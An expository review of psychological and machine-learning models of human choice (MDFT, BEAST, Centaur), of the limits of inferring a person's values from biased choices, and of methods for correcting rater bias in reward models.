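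These models describe populations. For instance, all the Danish drivers share one set of parameters, and a passenger who made one or two journeys would provide far too few choices to fit MDFT. The parameters still matter for policy because governments use surveys like these to decide how much a minute saved on the road is worth. In the Danish data, travel time counted 23 per cent less relative to cost under MDFT than under logit.

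### Combining theory with machine learning

The largest comparisons of models use gambles, which researchers can generate by the thousand. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trained neural networks on choices simulated by a psychological model, then on people's choices. The networks start with the psychological model's predictions and depart from them where people chose differently, so they need less human data.

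In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used a much larger dataset to search for a better theory. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, established theories, including prospect theory, left much of the variation in choices unexplained even when neural networks tuned their parameters and functional forms. The best account was a mixture of existing theories, with the mix depending on features of the gamble such as its largest outcome.

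The psychological model in the 2019 work was BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"). In this model, a person estimates each gamble's average payoff and also imagines a few outcomes, sometimes accurately and sometimes with a distortion, such as treating every outcome as equally likely. They add the estimate to the average imagined payoff, along with some noise, and take the gamble with the higher total.

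*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports an open competition to predict choices between pairs of gambles. Competitors could train their models on 210 problems and then had to predict how often people would choose each gamble in 60 new problems. The organisers released the answers only after the deadline. They scored each of the 20 entries by how many people one would have to observe for their average choice to predict the next person's choice as well as the model did.

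| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with BEAST as an input | 1 | 23.7 |
| Psychological model based on BEAST, no machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The winner, later named BEAST-GB, is a gradient-boosting program, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs include BEAST's predictions and separate measures of the tendencies that BEAST combines. Removing either made it less accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so the machine learning mostly made small corrections to a good theory. The difference between first and second place could easily have been due to chance.

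On the problems that prospect theory was designed for, the choice of theory affected scores more than adding machine learning did. BEAST scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. Giving their predictions to a machine-learning program raised the scores only to 16.8 and 7.6.

The score rewards accurate forecasts of a crowd. A program could learn that 60 per cent of people will take a gamble without having any idea which 60 per cent. BEAST represents individual differences by giving each simulated person random parameters from a fixed range, and, as *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) notes, researchers calibrate that range to a population instead of fitting the model to each participant. This is enough to forecast the effect of a new lottery, but it doesn't tell an adviser how a particular client feels about risk. (The competition had a separate track for predicting individuals,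 in problems that other people had already answered.)

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a single model on 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the responses. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

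The table shows the average loss per response, which is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Learning which of three options pays best | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

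Centaur predicted the responses of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Its loss of 0.44 means it typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the response a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur's uncertainty about a response was also a better predictor of response time than the cognitive models' uncertainty.

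The transfer tests vary in difficulty. In one, a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships, but the task was otherwise familiar. Centaur could interpolate to the task with three options, because Psych-101 already contained similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The logic problems are the most convincing test, because the researchers had kept all logical reasoning out of the training data. But Centaur was compared only with Llama on these problems, since no existing cognitive model could generalize to them.

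Centaur also had the advantage that it can adapt to each participant, because it reads everything they have done so far in the session before predicting their next response. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of treating Centaur's accuracy as evidence of human-like thinking, describes the baseline for one task as a cognitive model fitted to some people and tested on others. A model fitted to the same person's earlier choices, as in Berkowitsch and colleagues' studies, would have been a stronger baseline.

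Other critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed its instructions, for example by telling it always to give a particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the usual human responses, although human participants would have followed the new instruction. If Liu and Ding are right, Centaur relies partly on patterns in the responses themselves, and its predictions may fail when a change in the task changes what people do.

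*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with enough regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on non-human behaviour in a game that involved predicting an opponent's strategy. Much like the human participants, Centaur predicted humans better (64 per cent correct) than an artificial agent with matched statistics (35 per cent). But Centaur had already been trained on human data, so this result doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method could learn from other data.

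Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a guide for building theories. If it predicts a choice that a simple theory gets wrong, the choice was predictable and the theory needs work. This is a reasonable use for a model without a mechanism. *Centaur: A model without a theory* disputes Centaur's contribution to theory but calls Psych-101 a valuable resource. The lack of a mechanism is a problem for preference learning, because no number inside Centaur is known to represent how much the student cares about health. A learner could use Centaur to predict the student's choices from many hypothetical menus and fit weights to those predictions, but the weights would also reflect any context effects Centaur had learned.

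*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and finds that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it match human behaviour less closely. A chatbot is therefore less suited to predicting what a customer would choose than the raw model it was built from. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies Centaur's training to models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, which need far less computing power to run.

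*Cross-Centaur* (2026) comes closest to the problem of learning about a person. Its model uses a participant's behaviour in one experiment to predict the same participant's behaviour in another. In one of the tests, its loss per response was 0.11 lower than Centaur's (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.17), equivalent to giving the actual responses about 12 per cent more probability. A stable taste should show up across tasks, so predicting someone's behaviour in a different experiment is a better test of whether a model has learned something lasting about them than predicting their next response in the same session.

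### When psychological structure helps

Theory is most useful when human data are scarce. Plonsky and colleagues note that machine learning without theory has predicted human decisions well from large datasets, but had done much worse than purely behavioural models on choices between lotteries, where the datasets were smaller. In their competition, with 210 problems to learn from, the one entry without theory came 16th. Data about any one person are even scarcer. Berkowitsch and colleagues had 72 choices per student in Study 1, and a neural network trained from scratch on one student's choices would have learned little.

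But assuming a structure for people's choices helps only if that structure is roughly right. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) simulated people who followed one of five rules, including MLBA, and trained four learning methods on between 10 and 100 of their choices. Flexible methods such as Gaussian processes generally predicted new choices better than logistic regression, which assumes that choices depend on a weighted sum of its inputs. None of the four methods assumed the structure of MLBA, so the simulations don't show how well a method with the right theory would have done.

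Three of the rules used to simulate choices also include a coefficient α that is meant to make choices more consistent, but in the published formula it favours whichever option is on the left. At the usual setting of 10, a simulated person would choose the left of two equally good options 91 per cent of the time. If the program used the same formula, the results for those rules provide little evidence about learning from consistent choosers.

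A process model such as MDFT can be safer when the chosen model might be wrong. Hancock and colleagues' 2021 paper includes 5,000 simulated choices among four ways to travel, generated by logit and MDFT in turn. MDFT fitted the logit-generated choices only 5 points worse than logit did, while logit fitted the MDFT-generated choices 54 points worse than MDFT did. The comparison would come out differently with a few dozen choices from one person, as Study 1 showed, because there would be too little data to estimate MDFT's extra parameters.

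New contexts are harder for every method. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the journal version of Plonsky and colleagues' work, argues that basing predictions on theory helps even when data are plentiful, and reports that BEAST-GB generalised well to experiments outside its training data. A network trained on one large dataset can learn that dataset's peculiarities. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that the online participants in Choices13k, a dataset of more than 13,000 gambling problems, often split their choices nearly evenly even when one gamble was plainly better. The paper attributes this to extra noise, which a network would learn as if it were part of how people value gambles.

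MDFT has its best results on choices with strong context effects, which the big machine-learning comparisons barely test. Every problem in Plonsky and colleagues' competition had two options, so no entry could gain by predicting an attraction or compromise effect. Berkowitsch and colleagues compared MDFT only with logit and probit, which can't produce the attraction effect. A more informative test would give MDFT and a model like Centaur the same person's earlier choices from sets of three options, then compare how well they predict that person's choices when the decoys move to positions new to both models.

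## Whether the fitted parameters are what the person wants

A model can predict someone's choices well and still be a poor guide to acting on their behalf. Suppose a car buyer usually chooses car B when only A and B are on offer, but usually chooses A when the dealer adds a decoy slightly worse than A. If an assistant has to buy one car for this person, their past choices support both A and B.

MDFT can produce this pattern, for example when A scores 5 for quality and 1 for economy, B scores 1 and 5, and the decoy scores 4.5 and 0.5. The buyer thinks about quality 45 per cent of the time, has unlimited time, and otherwise has the same parameters as the student in the cafeteria.

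| Cars on offer | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33% | 67% | – |
| A, B and decoy | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| A, B and decoy, with inhibition set to zero | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Without inhibition the decoy has no effect, so the fitted model seems to favour buying B. The argument runs:

1. Choices come from a person's values together with a process of deliberation.
2. A fitted process model separates the values from the process.
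3. The values are what the person wants.
4. So the assistant should act on the values and buy B.

Critics have challenged each of the first three steps.

### Whether the values exist before the choice

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between bets of about equal average value, such as a 35/36 chance of $4 and an 11/36 chance of $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but demanded more money to sell the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. If both answers came from a stored value, people should have set a higher price on the bet they chose. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that different questions lead them to construct different preferences.

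Query theory, which Eric Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2007, describes one way this could happen. In this theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions bring more reasons to mind than the later ones. Sellers of a mug think first about why it is worth having, while buyers think first about why it isn't. On a scale from −1 (all the reasons against the mug come first) to 1 (all the reasons for it come first), sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers made people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. A decoy might similarly prompt the buyer to think first about A's good points.

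*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and argues that preferences are products of social learning rather than causes of behaviour, and that maximising utility is itself a script people learn to follow. The paper claims to explain the same behaviour as rational-choice theory with fewer assumptions. This is debatable because it makes the very flexible assumption that people have a mental network that can learn to complete almost any social pattern.

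Noise alone can produce some apparent inconsistencies. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which combinations of choices and stated valuations are possible when preferences are stable but the two tasks have different amounts of noise. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to someone. They might choose $5 over the bet 90 per cent of the time but name a price below $5 only 60 per cent of the time, because naming a price is harder. But if the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, both figures must be on the same side of 50 per cent, so this kind of noise can't explain why the car buyer's majority choice changes.

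But the buyer may already have some preference before deliberating. In the example, B is ahead of A by only 0.4 points. If the buyer thought about quality 30 per cent of the time instead of 45, they would choose B in 97 per cent of cases without the decoy and still in 72 per cent with it. The decoys in Huber and colleagues' experiment also had only a modest effect on average. People probably have rough values that settle easy choices, while close ones depend on how they deliberate.

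### Many ways to split the same behaviour

Suppose an observer knows exactly what the buyer would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even this would not reveal the buyer's values. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores actions and situations, and the planner p turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if

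p(R) = π

For every reward function R, some planner fits the person's behaviour, such as one that ignores R and outputs the policy π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

If the buyer always made their majority choice, all of these descriptions would predict the same purchases:

| What the buyer wants | How the buyer decides |
|---|---|
| B | Well, except when a decoy misleads them |
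| A | Well, but only when a decoy helps them to see A's advantages |
| A if there is a decoy, otherwise B | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule |
| Whichever car they don't buy | By always picking the worst option |

The last three descriptions look absurd, but preferring simpler descriptions would not rule them out, because they are among the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Since applying p to R gives the behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and each absurd description needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. For example, a program for the perfect decider gives a reward of 1 to whatever the buyer does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward.

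We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible description from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back takes almost no extra code.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that sensible descriptions are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong about this, a learner that relies on simplicity has no reason to reject the absurd descriptions.

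Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd descriptions, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares such descriptions to scientific theories that always make identical predictions. No data could change their relative probability. Which description we used wouldn't affect our predictions, but it would affect which car an assistant recommended to the buyer. Without further assumptions, the assistant would minimize its worst-case loss by tossing a coin.

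People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Fitting MDFT also relies on such an assumption, because the researcher decides in advance that the buyer deliberates as MDFT describes. Good predictions can support MDFT as a description of the buyer's behaviour, but they can't show that inhibition is a mistake.

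### Evidence from outside the choices

How a person reaches a decision can also be evidence of what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she worked out her chance of winning from the cards and stayed in because it was above 50 per cent, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, and stayed in for that reason, she wants to flatter him. With a real person, though, it is hard to know what the steps in the brain mean.

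Eye tracking gives some evidence about such steps in car buying. If the buyer looked back and forth between A and the decoy before choosing A, that would suggest that the comparison influenced the choice. It wouldn't show whether the buyer was right to be influenced by the comparison.

A learner can also study a person's biases in tasks where it already knows what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, including a method that estimates a driver's skill by assuming that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Trueblood and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged the guilt of criminal suspects, provides similar evidence about decoys, because taste plays no part in judging guilt. This is some reason to treat a decoy's effect on car buyers as a bias too, but people may choose cars differently.

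Economists usually settle the question by assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices depend on rewards, on beliefs about what will happen, and on how much the person cares about the future, but can't determine all three on their own. Suppose there are ten situations with three possible actions in each. There are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. One solution is to assume that the person's beliefs are accurate and to fix one reward in each situation, which leaves 20 unknowns. But if the buyer wrongly believes that A will hold its value, this method will count the false belief as a taste for A.

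If the learner knows what the person got wrong, it can sometimes correct for the mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a case where a person evaluates code without noticing a security flaw. An observer who knows exactly what the person believed can still infer their true values from their feedback.

Experimenting on the person can also help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among products that either work or fail, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes. A product that works half the time will seem to them to work 70 per cent of the time. They will make the same choices as an unbiased user whose products really do work that often, so the observer cannot tell from the choices which kind of user it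 is watching.

The observer can detect some biases by making a product fail repeatedly. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the product, but a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it because they ignore most failures of a product they already trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can make this test as reliable as they like if the user starts out confident enough, but it can fail for biases that don't depend on the user's beliefs.

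This doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, in which the observer already knows how the person would respond to any experiment. The test depends on Biechy and colleagues' assumption that users want products that work. Likewise, if an assistant hid the decoy and the buyer switched to B, that would confirm that the decoy caused the choice of A, but not that B is the car the buyer really wants.

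### When the assumed model is wrong

An assistant that has to assume some model of the buyer could assume the wrong one. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, an observer that wrongly assumed the chooser was noisily rational could end up with worse estimates than its initial guess.

But an observer who knew the chooser's bias often learned more about their preferences than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed. One who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot about speed. The observer had to tell apart four possible sets of preferences. The short-sighted driver's behaviour gave it about half of the information it needed, and the far-sighted driver's gave it almost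 none.

The decoy could be informative in the same way. A buyer who always took the car with the higher additive value would choose B from both sets. If MDFT is right, a buyer who switches to A also reveals that they find A and the decoy similar.

An observer who knew the kind of bias often did better than the standard model, even when wrong about the bias's strength. These choosers were all simulated, but Hong and colleagues tested a similar idea with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the assumed model was to how they played, the more accurate the estimates of where they were trying to land.

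Their proof that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values depends on a condition that MDFT can break. Roughly, if raising a value has made some choice less likely, raising it further must not make that choice more likely again. Suppose the third car improves on both attributes, from below A to above it. In MDFT with unlimited time, B's share falls from 66 per cent to almost zero when the third car is nearly as good as A, then recovers to 25 per cent. The proof therefore doesn't cover a learner that estimates MDFT's scores, and a slightly wrong distance function might badly distort its estimates.

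Recent work models choosers more realistically. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, though it assumes that both the user and the observer know how the environment works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods assume people behave in a fixed way, and studies people who are still learning. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, reaches the most optimistic conclusion, that an observer can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail, but this still depends on having the right model of how people turn values into choices.

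### Whether the corrected preferences are the person's own

Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this practice treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. One of their examples is a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how the counter displays them. Infante and colleagues argue that even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer could still want the cake more when it is at the front, since this involves no error of reasoning.

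Their objection applies to the decoy too. Preferring A after seeing that it clearly beats another car isn't a logical error. In De Peuter and colleagues' model it is even reasonable, because the comparison is mild evidence that A is good. (That evidence is worth much less if the dealer added the decoy in order to sell A.)

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent, by asking what someone would choose if they knew more or thought more carefully. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid hidden preferences. In their approach, X is better than Y for a person only if they never choose Y when X is available. By this standard A and B are both better than the decoy, but neither is better than the other. An analyst can then exclude choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding, such as when the buyer took A only because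 they misread a price.

In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a more ambitious method, which uses prospect theory to measure a person's utilities and expected utility to advise them. The advice therefore leaves out loss aversion and probability weighting. Fitting MDFT and then setting inhibition to zero takes the same approach. Both methods give definite advice only because the analyst has decided which parts of the model represent errors.

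That decision is especially hard for the attention weights. Weighting the buyer's scores by attention gives 2.8 for A and 3.2 for B. If attention is part of the process rather than the buyer's values, the assistant should ignore these weights too. A then scores 5 and 1 and B scores 1 and 5, which is a tie, so the assistant has reason to favor B only if attention is a sign of what the buyer values.

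The weight a fitted model gives to an attribute is some evidence of how much the person values it, since people tend to think about what matters to them. But a car dealer can draw attention to quality by printing the fuel costs in small type, which doesn't change how much the buyer cares about money. Weights that stay the same across different displays, and that the buyer accepts on reflection, are therefore better evidence of values than weights from a single website.

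Alternatively, the buyer may have no overall preference between the two cars. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a person with competing goals who has to choose between options they can't rank. If they choose by weighting their goals at random each time, an observer will think they are making errors, although they are not being irrational. For a buyer like this, the decoy would decide a choice that their values leave open, and they would have no hidden preference for B.

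*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences record the conclusion of someone's thinking but not the reasons. Suppose the buyer wants an economical car because of a long commute. An assistant would need to know that reason to change its advice when the buyer starts working from home, and an attention weight of 0.55 for economy doesn't include it.

So the assistant should ask the buyer how much economy they would give up for better quality, without showing them the decoy. If it can't ask, B is the better guess, because the buyer usually chose it when the dealer had not added a decoy. But B's lead of 0.4 points depends on disputed weights and is no reason to overrule a buyer who asks for A. If the buyer says the cars are equally good, either will do.

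### Predicting purchases and serving the buyer

An assistant trained only to predict purchases would buy A whenever it saw a decoy, which would give dealers a reason to supply one. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of difficulty an "inversion problem". A recommender system predicts clicks when its designers want to know what people like, and a program that imitates a radiologist predicts quick diagnoses when its designers want the radiologist's considered judgement. People sometimes click mindlessly and experts get tired, so predicting their behaviour more accurately may still not give designers what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that designers should instead work backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it.

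This is a good reason to prefer MDFT to a pure predictor such as Centaur for this purpose, even if Centaur predicts better, because MDFT at least has parameters that stand for tastes. But working backwards from choices to tastes is also subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, so the designers still have to decide what counts as an error.

### Agents that decide with MDFT

Researchers have also built MDFT into artificial agents so that they make trade-offs as people do. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) built an agent that crosses a grid. The agent loses at least 4 points for each move, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for breaking a rule, such as entering a forbidden square. It isn't told the rules and has to infer them from demonstrations.

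It then computes two policies, one that only pursues the goal and one that also follows the rules. At every square it runs an MDFT deliberation in which the options are the possible moves and the attributes are the two policies. A move's score on each attribute is the probability that that policy would choose it, and the attention weights set how much the rules matter.

Glazier and colleagues compared the MDFT agent with one that takes a weighted average of the two policies and picks a move at random from the resulting probabilities. Suppose the goal policy gives three moves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule-following policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Whatever the weights, the middle move averages 1/3, and at least one of the other moves is as likely or more likely. MDFT can therefore favour the middle move as a compromise in cases where averaging can't. In tests on 100 grids,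 the MDFT agent took shorter routes, broke fewer rules and incurred lower penalties than the averaging agent.

Part of that advantage may come from less randomness rather than more human-like trade-offs. The averaging agent sometimes makes a poor move by chance, whereas MDFT adds up many moments of attention before it acts. When all attention goes to one policy, MDFT always makes that policy's best move. The demonstrations also came from a computed optimal policy rather than people, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent's trade-offs resemble human ones.

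*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) used MDFT as the slow, deliberate part of a larger system. A fast component proposes moves based on past experience, and a third component switches to MDFT when experience is lacking or confidence is low. The system relied more on the fast component as it gained experience, and it earned better rewards and decided more quickly than either component alone. Its routes were also similar to MDFT's own routes, which the paper used as its standard of human-likeness, so this similarity is not evidence about people.

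An assistant that imitated the car buyer this faithfully would fall for the decoy too. A better use of the model, which Glazier and colleagues also suggest, is to alert people to decisions they could improve. The assistant could tell the buyer that they would probably choose B if the third car weren't on the list. This requires only a good prediction and leaves the buyer to decide which choice was the mistake.

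### Reward models that allow for biased raters

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train reward models on human comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid raters' working conditions could systematically shift their judgements, and that a reward model would learn the shift as if it were a preference. It also proposes a way to check for this.

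A reward model that predicts raters better doesn't necessarily correct for their biases. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four measurements to the text of each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The best result rose from below 0.74 to 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The added measurements also make it easier to see what the reward model relies on. But if raters favour long answers out of carelessness, including length as an input can make the model reproduce that bias more accurately.

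Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to remove the biases. The standard model multiplies the difference between two responses' rewards by a constant β, which represents how reliable raters are. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own value:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a comparison with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. The second comparison therefore has almost no effect on the reward model.

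Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training with a fixed β of 1, a language model gave the correct answer to 1.8 per cent of test questions. With the adjusted β it got 67.6 per cent right, compared with 42.4 per cent before any training on these data. The method depends heavily on how well the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the adjustment improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, the improvement was at most one point.

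Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that biases can hide, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They respond that they intervene only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. That defense is most convincing when there is a correct answer. In one well-known problem, people judge that a former student activist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The choice between A and B has no such correct answer, so a judge that marked the choice of A as biased would impose a view of what the buyer ought to want.
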